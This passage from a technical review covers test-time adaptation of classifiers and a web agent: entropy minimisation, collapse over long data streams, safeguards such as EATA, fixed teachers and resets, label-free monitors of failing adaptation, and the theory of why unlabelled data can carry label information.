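In practice, pre-trained models favour their top class so strongly that this option is rarely used. COME therefore also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient can change the balance between the logits but doesn't push them all to get larger. The photograph's logits have a length of 2.10, and at that length no class can have a probability above 0.87.

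On ImageNet-C at the heaviest level of corruption, COME raised Tent's accuracy on a vision transformer from 52.8% to 61.2%, and SAR's from 54.2% to 64.2%. On snow, where Tent had collapsed to 10.5%, it reached 58.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately:

| Version of Tent | Average accuracy | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 52.8% | 10.6% |
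| Entropy with "I do not know" added | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary entropy, fixed logit length | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| Both changes | 61.2% | 51.7% |

The fixed length accounts for nearly all of the average gain, though the worst case improves most with both changes. The uncertainty term does little alone, possibly in part because u depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not determine. Adding 5 to every logit for the photograph leaves the probabilities unchanged but cuts u from 0.3 to 0.002.

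Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on confidence, for a model whose uncertainty has moved by at most δ from its starting value u_0:

max_k p_k ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u_0 − δ)))

The limit has no practical effect on ImageNet, because u_0 cannot exceed 1, so the exponent is −1,000 or lower and the limit is indistinguishable from 100%. The case for COME therefore rests on experiments, and their results are mixed. *ZeroSiam* reports tests that combined COME with DeYO's selection of images. With the images sorted by class, a ResNet-50's accuracy barely changed (30.4%, against 30.6% unadapted). On noisy images, the small transformer's accuracy fell to 0.2%. Fixing the length of the logits does not prevent every image from moving towards the same class.

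### A second branch that resists

ZeroSiam, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, borrows a device from methods that learn image features without labels. It runs the image through the network once and then makes two predictions from the same embedding. The target branch applies the classifier directly. The online branch first passes the embedding through a small extra layer, the predictor, which starts as an identity map and so initially changes nothing. The loss is

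L = H(p_online) + α D(p_online, p_target)

where D is a symmetric divergence between the two predictions and α is 1. The gradient treats p_target as a fixed number. Minimising the entropy sharpens the online prediction, and the divergence penalises it for moving away from the target. The predictor adds almost nothing to the running time, which at 193 seconds equals Tent's.

*ZeroSiam* defines shortcuts as "patterns learnable by an extremely simple network" that lower the loss without improving generalisation. The predictor is such a network, so easy ways of lowering entropy should appear there first, as a gap between the branches, which the divergence then penalises. The measurements fit this account, since the predictor moved further from the identity when the images arrived in a more unbalanced order, which is also when collapse is more likely.

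Simple solutions can also be useful, so simplicity alone cannot identify a shortcut. In the earlier example of foggy cats and dogs, adding the same shift to every score corrected a misclassified dog, and a very simple network can learn such a shift. Under the definition, the difference between a shortcut and a useful solution is whether generalisation improves, which nobody can check without labels.

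The tests used five networks and ImageNet-C at the heaviest level. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Test images | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | COME | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 29.0 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 50.1 |
| Sorted by class | 29.0 | 30.9 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 52.9 |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 29.9 | 14.3 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 44.2 |
| Adapted only on images first misclassified | 29.0 | 21.7 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 52.0 |

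The lead is smallest on mixed corruptions, where EATA, which also uses some images like the training data, reached 42.9%. When images arrive one at a time, COME averaged 43.0% and ZeroSiam 52.5%. The published averages for Tent and SAR in that test are unreliable because their rows for the small transformer exactly match the unadapted scores of two other networks.

The method also raised a language model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 24.6% to 28.6%, but most of that gain came from a competition set of 30 problems, where the model solved four problems instead of one.

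### Does the theorem rule out collapse?

*ZeroSiam* presents a theorem that the entropy of the online prediction stays above a positive floor, so training cannot end in a constant answer. The proof assumes a smooth loss, small enough learning rates and a target branch that has not collapsed, meaning it gives every class at least some minimum probability. The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since both branches share the encoder that adaptation changes.

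The proof also needs α to exceed the starting loss divided by a lower bound on the entropy of an uncollapsed prediction. The starting loss is itself the entropy of an uncollapsed prediction, so this ratio is at least 1, and the experiments, which fix α at 1, never meet the condition. If each of 1,000 classes keeps a probability of at least one in a million, the proof's lower bound is about 0.001 nats, so a starting entropy of 2.8 nats would require α above 2,800. In the experiments, accuracy already declined slightly at α = 2.5.

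One step is also wrong as stated, because it relies on the cross-entropy between the online and target predictions being at least the target's entropy. If the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with 0.6 on "cat", and the online branch is almost certain of "cat", the cross-entropy is about 0.51, below the target's entropy of 0.90.

A constant answer still minimises ZeroSiam's loss. If both branches give every image the same answer with complete certainty, the entropy and the divergence are both zero, their minimum. The protection against collapse must therefore come from the path that training takes. Ablations support this. When the experimenters also let the gradient change the target, average accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell from 51.6% to 20.5%. In another test, they ran Tent until the model collapsed, then switched to ZeroSiam with a randomly perturbed predictor, and the model recovered on four of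 seven corruptions.

### Where the information about labels comes from

None of these losses uses true labels, and most of them treat all classes alike. Entropy and the losses of SHOT, COME and ZeroSiam stay the same if the names of two classes are swapped in every prediction, so a classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat does as well on each of them as one that is always right. COME and ZeroSiam make some bad solutions harder to reach, but they add no information about which answers are correct.

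SHOT does add some information about the labels when the classes really are balanced. Knowing that exactly 50 of 100 photographs show cats rules out 92% of the possible labellings, but provides only 3.7 of the 100 bits in a full set of labels. Those bits can still matter, because they rule out giving every input the same label and can expose a skew like the one Nielen and colleagues found in the tumour classifier. If the assumption about the class shares is wrong, SHOT's balancing term pushes correct predictions towards errors.

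The rest of the information must come from the original training, through the parameters that adaptation leaves unchanged and the way the network groups similar images. There can be a lot of it even when nearly all the network's answers are wrong. On the noisy images, ZeroSiam raised the small transformer's accuracy from 1.8% to 26.5%. The network could still separate many of the classes, and preventing collapse gave adaptation time to match its answers to those classes again.

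## What happens when adaptation keeps running

Most of the results so far come from short runs. On ImageNet-C, experimenters usually adapt a model to one corruption at one strength, score it, and restore its original weights before moving on. A deployed model gets no such resets, so each update starts from the weights the previous one left, and the effects of bad updates can build up. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) names two risks of adapting this way. Errors in the model's own training signals can compound, and the model can lose abilities it gained from its original training data.

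### Streams of 7.5 million images

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how adaptation methods perform over long periods. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same network without adaptation. This is a sensible threshold for an operator, who can always switch adaptation off.

Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to every image, with one gradually fading as the other grows. They chose the steps of this transition so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout a stream, which required classifying more than 463 million corrupted images in advance. This network gets about 34% of images right on the easy streams, 17% on the medium streams and 2% on the hard streams. Each level has nine streams, which differ in the speed of change and the order of corruptions.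 A stream contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at 64 images per batch.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. The first column of results is an older test with 750,000 images.

| Method | Older test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
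| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (averaged teacher) | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (filtered entropy) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty on weight changes) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the easy streams, Tent's accuracy was about a ninth of the starting network's. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without training would have given 42.6%, so the entropy updates lowered accuracy by nearly 39 points. With resets, a filtered version of the same updates raised accuracy 6.7 points above the 42.6% baseline.

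Seven published methods did worse than the unadapted model in at least one of these tests, including some with built-in protection against collapse. EATA stayed above the unadapted model on the ResNet-50 but fell below it on a vision transformer, where its accuracy on the medium streams was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with resets.

### Why shorter tests missed the collapse

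The older test joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at their highest severity, into one sequence. ETA looked stable on it and more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy. CoTTA's accuracy was falling but finished above the unadapted model's, and the test didn't show where the decline would stop. The transformer with EATA beat its unadapted version by 4.3 points. All three fell below their unadapted models on at least some of the longer streams.

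Another problem was that the 15 corruptions differ in difficulty. Accuracy jumps up or down when the corruption changes, and these jumps can hide a slow decline. Holding the difficulty constant makes the decline visible.

A test that ends after a few hundred updates also measures ETA near its peak accuracy. On each corruption that Press and colleagues examined, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it. The decline fits the two phases of clustering described earlier, in which the clusters first tighten and later drift.

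Continued adaptation does not always lead to collapse. Press and colleagues analysed a toy network with one normalisation layer and one linear layer, trained as in Tent. Depending on the noise in the data, accuracy either rose and stayed high or rose and then collapsed. Because accuracy rises at first in both cases, one cannot tell from an early gain whether it will later collapse.

### Filtering images and holding the weights in place

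*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed EATA, which limits which images drive the updates and how far the weights can move. It skips the update for any image whose predictive entropy H exceeds 0.4 log K, where K is the number of classes. On ImageNet that threshold is 2.76 nats. Each remaining image gets a weight of exp(2.76 − H), so a prediction with an entropy of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with an entropy of 2.5.

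EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble a running average of earlier predictions, because these images would produce nearly the same gradient. This probably also protects against collapse, since a class that dominates recent predictions will dominate the average, and EATA will start to skip its images. On images with heavy random noise, the entropy weights cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding this filter cut it to 65.0%, and the method then trained on only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

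To hold the weights in place, EATA adds a penalty to the loss:

β Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of parameter θ_i, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ω_i measures how much the parameter matters on familiar images. To estimate ω_i, Niu and colleagues take about 2,000 unlabelled images similar to the training data, use the original model's predictions as labels, and average the squared gradient of the loss with respect to θ_i. Changing a parameter with large gradients therefore adds a larger penalty.

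The penalty raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4% on the medium CCC streams. It also slows useful adaptation, and it lowered accuracy by two points on the older test. A stronger penalty did not prevent the collapse on the vision transformer.

Niu and colleagues checked for lost abilities by testing the adapted models on clean ImageNet images. When Tent ran through the corruptions without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% after the first three corruptions. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original model's.

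### Averaged and fixed teachers

CoTTA uses a teacher network to supply the training targets. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of each image, and the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

The usual value of β is 0.999. Averaging smooths out the noise in individual updates, but it also gradually replaces the original weights. Their share of the teacher after n steps is β^n, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of weights that the student reached by training on the teacher's earlier labels.

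Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared this averaged teacher with one that never changes. They used CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards and reported the student's accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | No adaptation | Averaged teacher | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, once through | 18.0 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
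| ImageNet-C, 20 times through | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.3 |
| CCC | 16.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 |

After one pass, the fixed teacher and the averaged teacher give nearly the same results. After twenty, the student trained by the averaged teacher performs worse than the unadapted model. The student can learn from a fixed teacher because the two networks see differently altered versions of the picture, which teaches the student to give consistent answers despite the alterations. The fixed teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not get worse as the student changes.

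Sójka and colleagues then put fixed teachers into four complete methods and tested them on five long streams at two batch sizes. The methods ended at least a point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases with their original averaged teachers, and in three of 40 with fixed teachers.

A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. The complete CoTTA method reached 52.8% accuracy over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, the best result in the comparison, and replacing its teacher with a fixed one reduced that to 35.4%. A teacher that averages very slowly (β = 0.9999) also beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes, but fell far below it when Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100 passes. The better choice between these two teachers therefore depends on how long the model will run.

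### Resetting the model

Restoring the original weights removes all the damage from adaptation, along with everything the model learned from it. Resetting works in RDumb because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions reserved for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting too often wastes much of the run on relearning, while waiting a little too long lowers accuracy only slightly.

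Resets do not guarantee an improvement over the unadapted model. On the hard CCC streams, a Swin transformer reached 8.0% accuracy with resets and 9.3% with no adaptation. In Sójka and colleagues' tests with ten images per batch, RDumb got 51.5% on a set of drawings and paintings, against 54.7% for the unadapted model. Recomputing the normalisation statistics from such small batches alone lowered accuracy to 49.6%, and restoring the weights does not correct those statistics. But with 64 images per batch, RDumb had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, at 53.3%.

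Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, criticise resetting a model on a fixed schedule. Real changes in the data don't follow a schedule, so a reset may come long after the model has begun to fail or while it is adapting well. A full reset also sharply lowers accuracy, and the model needs time to recover.

Their alternative averages the logits over a batch, applies softmax, and computes the negative entropy. This number is close to −6.9 when the averaged prediction is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0 when all the probability is on one class. If it rises above its running average, the method resets some of the layers, starting from the output, where they expect damage to begin. The further the number has risen, the more layers it resets. A penalty also pulls all the adapted parameters towards averages of their past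 values, to recover useful learning that a reset erases. The pull is strongest on the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. On the hard CCC streams, Lim and colleagues report a relative improvement of 44% over the best previous method.

The trigger measures how concentrated the predictions are, which correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) in a test on the hard streams, where the classes are well mixed. If a real camera points at a herd of cows for an hour, correct predictions will also be concentrated, and the method may reset a model that is working. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids part of this problem by periodically reclassifying a stored bank of samples, one per class, and measuring the largest share assigned to a single class. The bank does not change when the camera turns towards cows. Neither check would detect a model that spreads wrong answers across the classes.

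### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

An operator needs a way to detect failing adaptation without labels. Weight growth is one possible measure, since entropy minimisation makes the weights larger in every layer, but in the RDumb experiments they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

Weighted Flips, the accuracy estimate from *The Entropy Enigma* mentioned earlier, uses changes in the answers instead. Press and colleagues apply it as follows.

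1. The original model classifies 1,000 of the new images.
2. The model adapts for 1,000 steps and classifies the same images again.
3. For every image whose answer has changed, the method adds the image's original confidence rank, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most confident.
4. A fitted curve turns the total, W, into an estimated accuracy, 75.66 − 0.32 W + 0.00036 W².

If 200 answers change and their average rank is 0.5, W is 100 and the estimate is 47%. If none change, the estimate is 75.66%, which is close to the network's accuracy on clean photographs. Press and colleagues fitted the curve using labelled images, both clean and corrupted, and it worked for several other networks without refitting. The mean error was 5.75 points, but some errors were much larger. The largest was 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

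Adaptation changes the most answers on badly clustered images, so the estimate reflects how hard the new images were for the original model. An operator cannot use it to tell whether adaptation has helped, because a changed answer may be a correction or a new mistake. W can be the same whether 100 of the 1,000 images change from wrong to right, which raises accuracy by ten points, or from right to wrong, which lowers it by ten.

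The estimate also misses confident mistakes that never change. When a whole group of tumour images starts on the wrong side of the boundary and adaptation pushes the images further from it, no answers flip, so the estimate is as high as it would be for a correct model.

### Betting on a change in entropy

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor entropy with a betting game. Before deployment, the original model classifies held-out images from the same source as its training data, and the monitor stores the entropy of each prediction. For each new image, u is the share of stored entropies lower than the entropy of the model's prediction for that image. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.

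The monitor starts with one unit of toy money and bets that this average has moved. After image j its wealth is

S_j = S_{j−1} × (1 + ε_j (u_j − 0.5))

The stake ε_j lies between −2 and 2, and the monitor must set it before seeing the image. A negative stake increases the wealth when entropy is unusually low. If the entropies still match, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound holds however long the monitor runs, so the operator can check the wealth after every image. Suppose a collapsing model produces entropies so low that u is 0.01 for each image. With a stake of −1, each image multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and the wealth passes 100 after 12 images.

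The bet tests only the average of u. If half the images had unusually low entropy and half unusually high, the average could still be 0.5, and the wealth would not grow. An alarm also does not necessarily mean the model is failing, since fog would trigger one by raising a healthy model's entropy.

Bar and colleagues also use the monitor to steer adaptation. Their method trains the model to match its entropies to the stored ones, which may mean raising them. In a simulated two-class problem with no distribution shift, ordinary entropy minimisation led the model to give the same answer for every input, while entropy matching barely moved the decision boundary. But matching assumes that a good model should be as certain about the new images as about the old. If noise has destroyed the relevant detail in the new images, this would make the model too certain. A model can also match every stored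 entropy while consistently confusing two classes, and the monitor would not detect the error.

### An alarm based on estimated errors

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to detect a rise in the error rate itself. Their method flags predictions whose top probability falls below a cut-off. It uses labelled source images to choose the cut-off and to measure how often correct predictions are flagged. The estimated minimum error on new data is the share of new predictions that are flagged, minus the share of all source predictions that were correct but flagged. If 40% of new predictions are flagged, and 5% of source predictions were correct but flagged, the estimated minimum error is 35%. The method raises an alarm when a statistical lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

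This calculation assumes that any increase in false flags from the source data to the new data is no larger than the number of errors that go unflagged. Checking this requires labels for the new data. The formal guarantee also covers only false alarms. A model that makes its mistakes with high confidence will produce few flags and a low estimate, so the alarm may not go off even when the assumption holds.

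Averaging the error over all batches since deployment slows the response. Suppose a model has run for 10,000 batches at its normal error of 20%, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points. If its error then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 2,000 batches to reach 25%, even with perfect measurements.

Operators who have labelled source images can use them more directly by periodically testing the adapted model on them. This would have revealed Tent's fall to 0% accuracy on clean photographs, but it would not reveal a failure confined to the new kind of image.

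### Choosing settings without labels

A safeguard's settings can matter as much as the method. When Press and colleagues raised EATA's entropy threshold from 0.4 log K to 0.7 log K, its accuracy fell almost to chance at all three CCC levels, while the version with resets did not collapse. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's learning rate (the size of each update) by ten, its accuracy over 20 passes through ImageNet-C dropped from 52.8% to 4.1%. With a fixed teacher, the same change lowered accuracy from 35.4% to 25.7%.

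Researchers usually use labels to make these choices. Press and colleagues chose the 1,000-step interval using labelled corruptions reserved for tuning. Sójka and colleagues describe choosing such settings, known as hyperparameters, as an open challenge, and cite 2023 work on the problem by Zhao and colleagues. They add that a good choice may depend on facts the operator does not know in advance, such as how long the deployment will last.

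Entropy is a poor way to rank models, as the five runs of DeYO with nearly equal entropy and very different accuracy showed. The problem is worse when adaptation continues for a long time, because the setting that reaches the lowest entropy may be the one in which the model collapses most completely.

### A web-browsing agent

The same problem appears in language models that act over many steps. In *One Rollout Is All You Get*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested entropy minimisation on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads screenshots and operates websites by clicking and typing. After each task, the system updated a small set of added weights to lower the average entropy of the tokens the model had just written. It learned from every attempt, successful or not, without seeing the benchmark's scores.

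The agent attempted 137 tasks from VisualWebArena and 108 from WebArena, two collections of simulated websites. It went through each collection three times, and the sites were reset between rounds. The frozen model's scores are averages of three runs.

| | Tasks won in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Average entropy, first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, frozen | 22, 18, 21 | 61 | not reported |
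| Run 1 | 18, 4, 1 | 23 | 0.116 to 0.014 nats |
| Run 2 | 22, 10, 4 | 36 | 0.113 to 0.012 nats |
| Run 3 | 20, 6, 8 | 34 | 0.114 to 0.014 nats |
| WebArena, frozen | 20, 22, 23 | 65 | not reported |
| Run 1 | 21, 24, 21 | 66 | 0.111 to 0.016 nats |
| Run 2 | 22, 19, 17 | 58 | 0.107 to 0.015 nats |
| Run 3 | 24, 24, 22 | 70 | 0.113 to 0.014 nats |

Entropy fell by a factor of seven to nine in all six runs, even though the agent lost about half its successes on one collection and stayed at the frozen model's level on the other. An operator watching entropy would have seen nearly the same curve in both. The decline was also hard to see in the first round, when the adapted agents completed 18 to 22 of the VisualWebArena tasks and the frozen model completed 22.

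The change in behaviour was easier to see. On VisualWebArena, the agent increasingly ended tasks at the first step, either by giving an answer or by declaring the job done. In the first run, it did so on 55 tasks in round one and 117 of 137 in round three, compared with about 35 per round for the frozen model. Counting these episodes requires no labels, but a high count is not a reliable sign that adaptation is going wrong. On WebArena, the run with the most one-step endings, 18 in its last round against about 6 for the frozen model, also solved the most tasks.

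An operator could undo the damage by resetting the added weights to zero, which restores the frozen agent exactly. Wang and colleagues did not test any method for deciding when to reset them.

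## When a model's own labels carry usable information

A labelling sorts inputs into groups and gives each group a name. A natural objection to every method described so far is that a model's predictions cannot contain knowledge the model lacks. If a classifier labels foxes as dogs, its pseudo-labels repeat the mistake, and training on them adds no outside information. Whether this objection holds depends on whether we mean the grouping or the naming.

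### Names and groups

Entropy carries no information about the names, because swapping two classes in every prediction leaves it unchanged. The same is true of any permutation π of the K classes:

H(p_π(1), …, p_π(K)) = H(p_1, …, p_K)

Therefore, K! classifiers (K × (K − 1) × … × 1) share each value of the objective, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them. The class names have to come from the starting model, which learned them from labels.

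Naming the classes accounts for a small part of the information in a set of labels. Labelling 100 photographs as cat or dog takes 100 bits, one for each photograph. If the photographs are already sorted into two correct piles, one bit is enough to identify the cat pile, so the sorting accounts for the other 99. For 50,000 photographs in 1,000 equally common classes, matching names to groups takes about 8,500 of some 498,000 bits, less than 2%.

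Under suitable assumptions, unlabelled inputs can supply the groups. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a classifier can recover the true classes almost exactly, apart from their names, if it gives similar inputs the same answer and uses every class often enough. They measure its error after the most favourable renaming:

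min_π P(π(G(x)) ≠ G*(x))

where G(x) is the classifier's answer and G*(x) is the true class.

A model does not extract this information just by fitting its pseudo-labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) points out that a classifier already agrees with every pseudo-label it produced, so multiplying its scores by a large number fits those labels perfectly without changing any of its answers. To learn anything, the model needs a constraint that stops it from copying itself, such as a limit on the size of its weights or a requirement that it give the same answer for altered copies of an input.

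Grandvalet and Bengio reach a similar conclusion from statistics. We usually fit a classifier by maximising the log probability it gives to what we know about each input's label. For an unlabelled input, we know only that it belongs to one of the classes. The class probabilities add up to 1, and log 1 is 0, so the input contributes nothing unless we assume some link between inputs and labels.

### Clusters with a gap between them

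The best-known link between the distribution of inputs and their labels is the cluster assumption, that inputs form clusters and that inputs in the same cluster mostly belong to the same class. The boundary between two classes should then run through a sparse region. Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, called this assumption the key to successful semi-supervised learning and built three algorithms on it. One measured distances in a way that emphasised the sparse regions between clusters, another used gradient descent to place the boundary in a sparse region, and the third combined the two. Entropy minimisation also pushes the boundary towards sparse regions, because predictions have the highest entropy for the inputs nearest the boundary.

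Suppose one number, x, describes each photograph. It averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The classes are equally common. The classifier predicts "cat" when x is above a boundary b. The cat logit minus the dog logit is 4(x − b), and adaptation can change only b.

| Boundary b | Average entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 97.7% |
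| 1 | 0.102 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 75.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.132 | 65.4% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 50.1% |

When the boundary starts at 1, entropy decreases to the left, so small descent steps move the boundary into the gap at 0 and accuracy rises by almost six points. When it starts at 2.5, entropy decreases to the right, so the boundary moves away from both clusters until the classifier calls nearly every photograph a dog. The outcome changes at a starting position of about 2, the centre of the cat cluster, where the classifier gets half the cats wrong.

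A boundary at 5 has much lower entropy than one in the gap, so descent reaches the gap only if it starts on the gap's side of the dividing point. That point also depends on how sharply the classifier's confidence changes with x. With a flatter score of x − b, inputs far from the boundary have more influence, and even a boundary that starts at 1 drifts to the right.

Clusters can also fail to match the classes. In Grandvalet and Bengio's simulation of this case, labelled examples kept entropy minimisation from doing harm. A mixture model, which fits one cloud of points to each class, had no such control, and its error rose steadily as they added unlabelled points.

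Grandvalet and Bengio may have met the same problem in real data. Their task was to recognise seven facial expressions in 375 photographs, with several of each person. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar labelled picture, had an error of 63.1%. They suggest that the most similar picture was often of the same person with a different expression. Kernel logistic regression, which fits a smooth boundary to all the pictures, had an error of 53.6%. Adding entropy minimisation lowered this only to 52.0%, whereas people misread about 20% of the pictures.

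The clusters must also be far enough apart. In their simulations, unlabelled inputs helped most when the classes overlapped little, so that the best possible classifier made few errors. A shift can also remove the gap between clusters, as it did in Nielen and colleagues' tumour images.

### Inputs that the label causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that whether the distribution of inputs reveals anything about labels depends on which causes the other. They assume that nothing unobserved causes both, and that the process turning a cause into its effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. Knowing the distribution of causes then tells us nothing about the process, and vice versa.

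If the input x causes the label y, that process is P(y | x), exactly what a classifier has to learn. More unlabelled inputs improve our knowledge of P(x), which by assumption contains no information about P(y | x), so they cannot help. If the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs is

P(x) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y)

When the class produces the input, the distribution of inputs is a mixture of what each class produces, so its shape can show where the classes lie. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. The photographs in the boundary example are similar, since being a cat makes x average +2.

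Suppose we predict whether a water pipe is frozen from the temperature around it, so that the input causes the label. The readings cluster around 2 °C in winter and 20 °C in summer, leaving a gap centred near 11 °C. Entropy minimisation would tend to move the decision boundary towards that gap and classify every pipe as frozen in winter, although water freezes at 0 °C. The gap's position depends on the climate, which doesn't affect the freezing point.

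To test the idea, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three published studies by causal direction and compared the results. In one study of 26 datasets, self-training did not significantly reduce the error on any of the three where they judged that the inputs caused the label, but it did on several where the label caused the inputs or shared a cause with them. In another study, which tested a method for predicting numbers, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target caused some of the inputs (p = 0.016) and usually made little difference on the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65).

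The evidence fits the theory but is limited. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, and only a few of these datasets were causal. The p-value of 0.016 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. A p-value of 0.65 from nine datasets does not show that unlabelled data had no effect on them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language processing.

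Unlabelled data may not help even when the label causes the input. For example, a person's facial expression affects their photograph, but so does their identity, and the photographs may cluster by identity rather than expression.

Many real inputs include both causes and effects of the label. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) consider predicting a disease from both risk factors and symptoms. They argue that the useful information is in how symptoms vary among patients with the same risk factors. If patients of the same age split into two groups by body temperature, the groups may well be the sick and the healthy, but a gap in the patients' ages does not indicate who is sick.

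### Correcting errors through neighbouring inputs

Wei and colleagues show how a model can end up more accurate than the pseudo-labels it trains on. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as a slight shift of the picture, can turn both into the same picture. Their expansion assumption is that any small group of inputs from one class has a considerably larger group of neighbours. For class i, with P_i the distribution of its inputs,

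P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1} for every group V with P_i(V) ≤ a

Here N(V) is the group V together with its neighbours. If c is 5, any group that makes up 2% of the cats must, together with its neighbours, make up at least 10%. The second assumption, separation, is that small changes to an input alter its true class for only a small share μ of inputs.

The classifier then trains both to agree with the pseudo-labels and to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Suppose there are 100 cats, the starting model has labelled ten of them "dog", and c is 5. If a classifier that always gives neighbours the same answer copies the wrong label on v of those ten, it must also call all their neighbours dogs, which makes at least 5v cats in total. Only v of these have the pseudo-label "dog", because v already counts every mislabelled cat that the classifier calls a dog. The classifier therefore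 contradicts at least 4v correct labels to match v wrong ones, so it fits the pseudo-labels better by answering "cat" for all 100.

The theorem also covers classifiers that are not perfectly consistent, which makes its guarantee weaker. Let ā be the share of mislabelled inputs in the worst-labelled class. It must be below 1/3, and groups up to that size must expand by a factor of more than 3. If c is the smaller of that factor and 1/ā, the best classifier for the combined objective satisfies

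error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Suppose μ is zero, every class has the same share of wrong labels, and expansion is strong enough that c equals 1/ā. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the resulting classifier has an error of at most 2.2%. The bound rises to 10% when 20% are wrong and to 25.7% when 30% are wrong. When one third are wrong, the bound is also one third, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

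Unlike the argument that random label errors average out, this one allows systematic errors. The starting model may get every small white dog wrong, as long as small white dogs are close enough to other dogs that it labelled correctly. If the misclassified dogs form an isolated group, expansion fails and they have no correctly labelled neighbours to contradict their labels.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of this objective on six pairs of datasets. They trained a classifier on labelled pictures of one kind and adapted it to unlabelled pictures of another. The consistency training used VAT, which finds the small change to a picture that most alters the prediction and trains the network to resist it. The full method added a penalty that makes this resistance carry over to new pictures. For pictures with the least plausible pseudo-labels, it dropped the labels and minimised entropy instead.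 The last column shows training with entropy, consistency and the original labelled pictures, but no pseudo-labels.

| Labelled pictures → new pictures | No adaptation | Pseudo-labels | With consistency | Full method | Entropy, no pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% | 20.6% |
| Handwritten digits → digits on photographic backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 28.9% |
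| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% | 42.8% |
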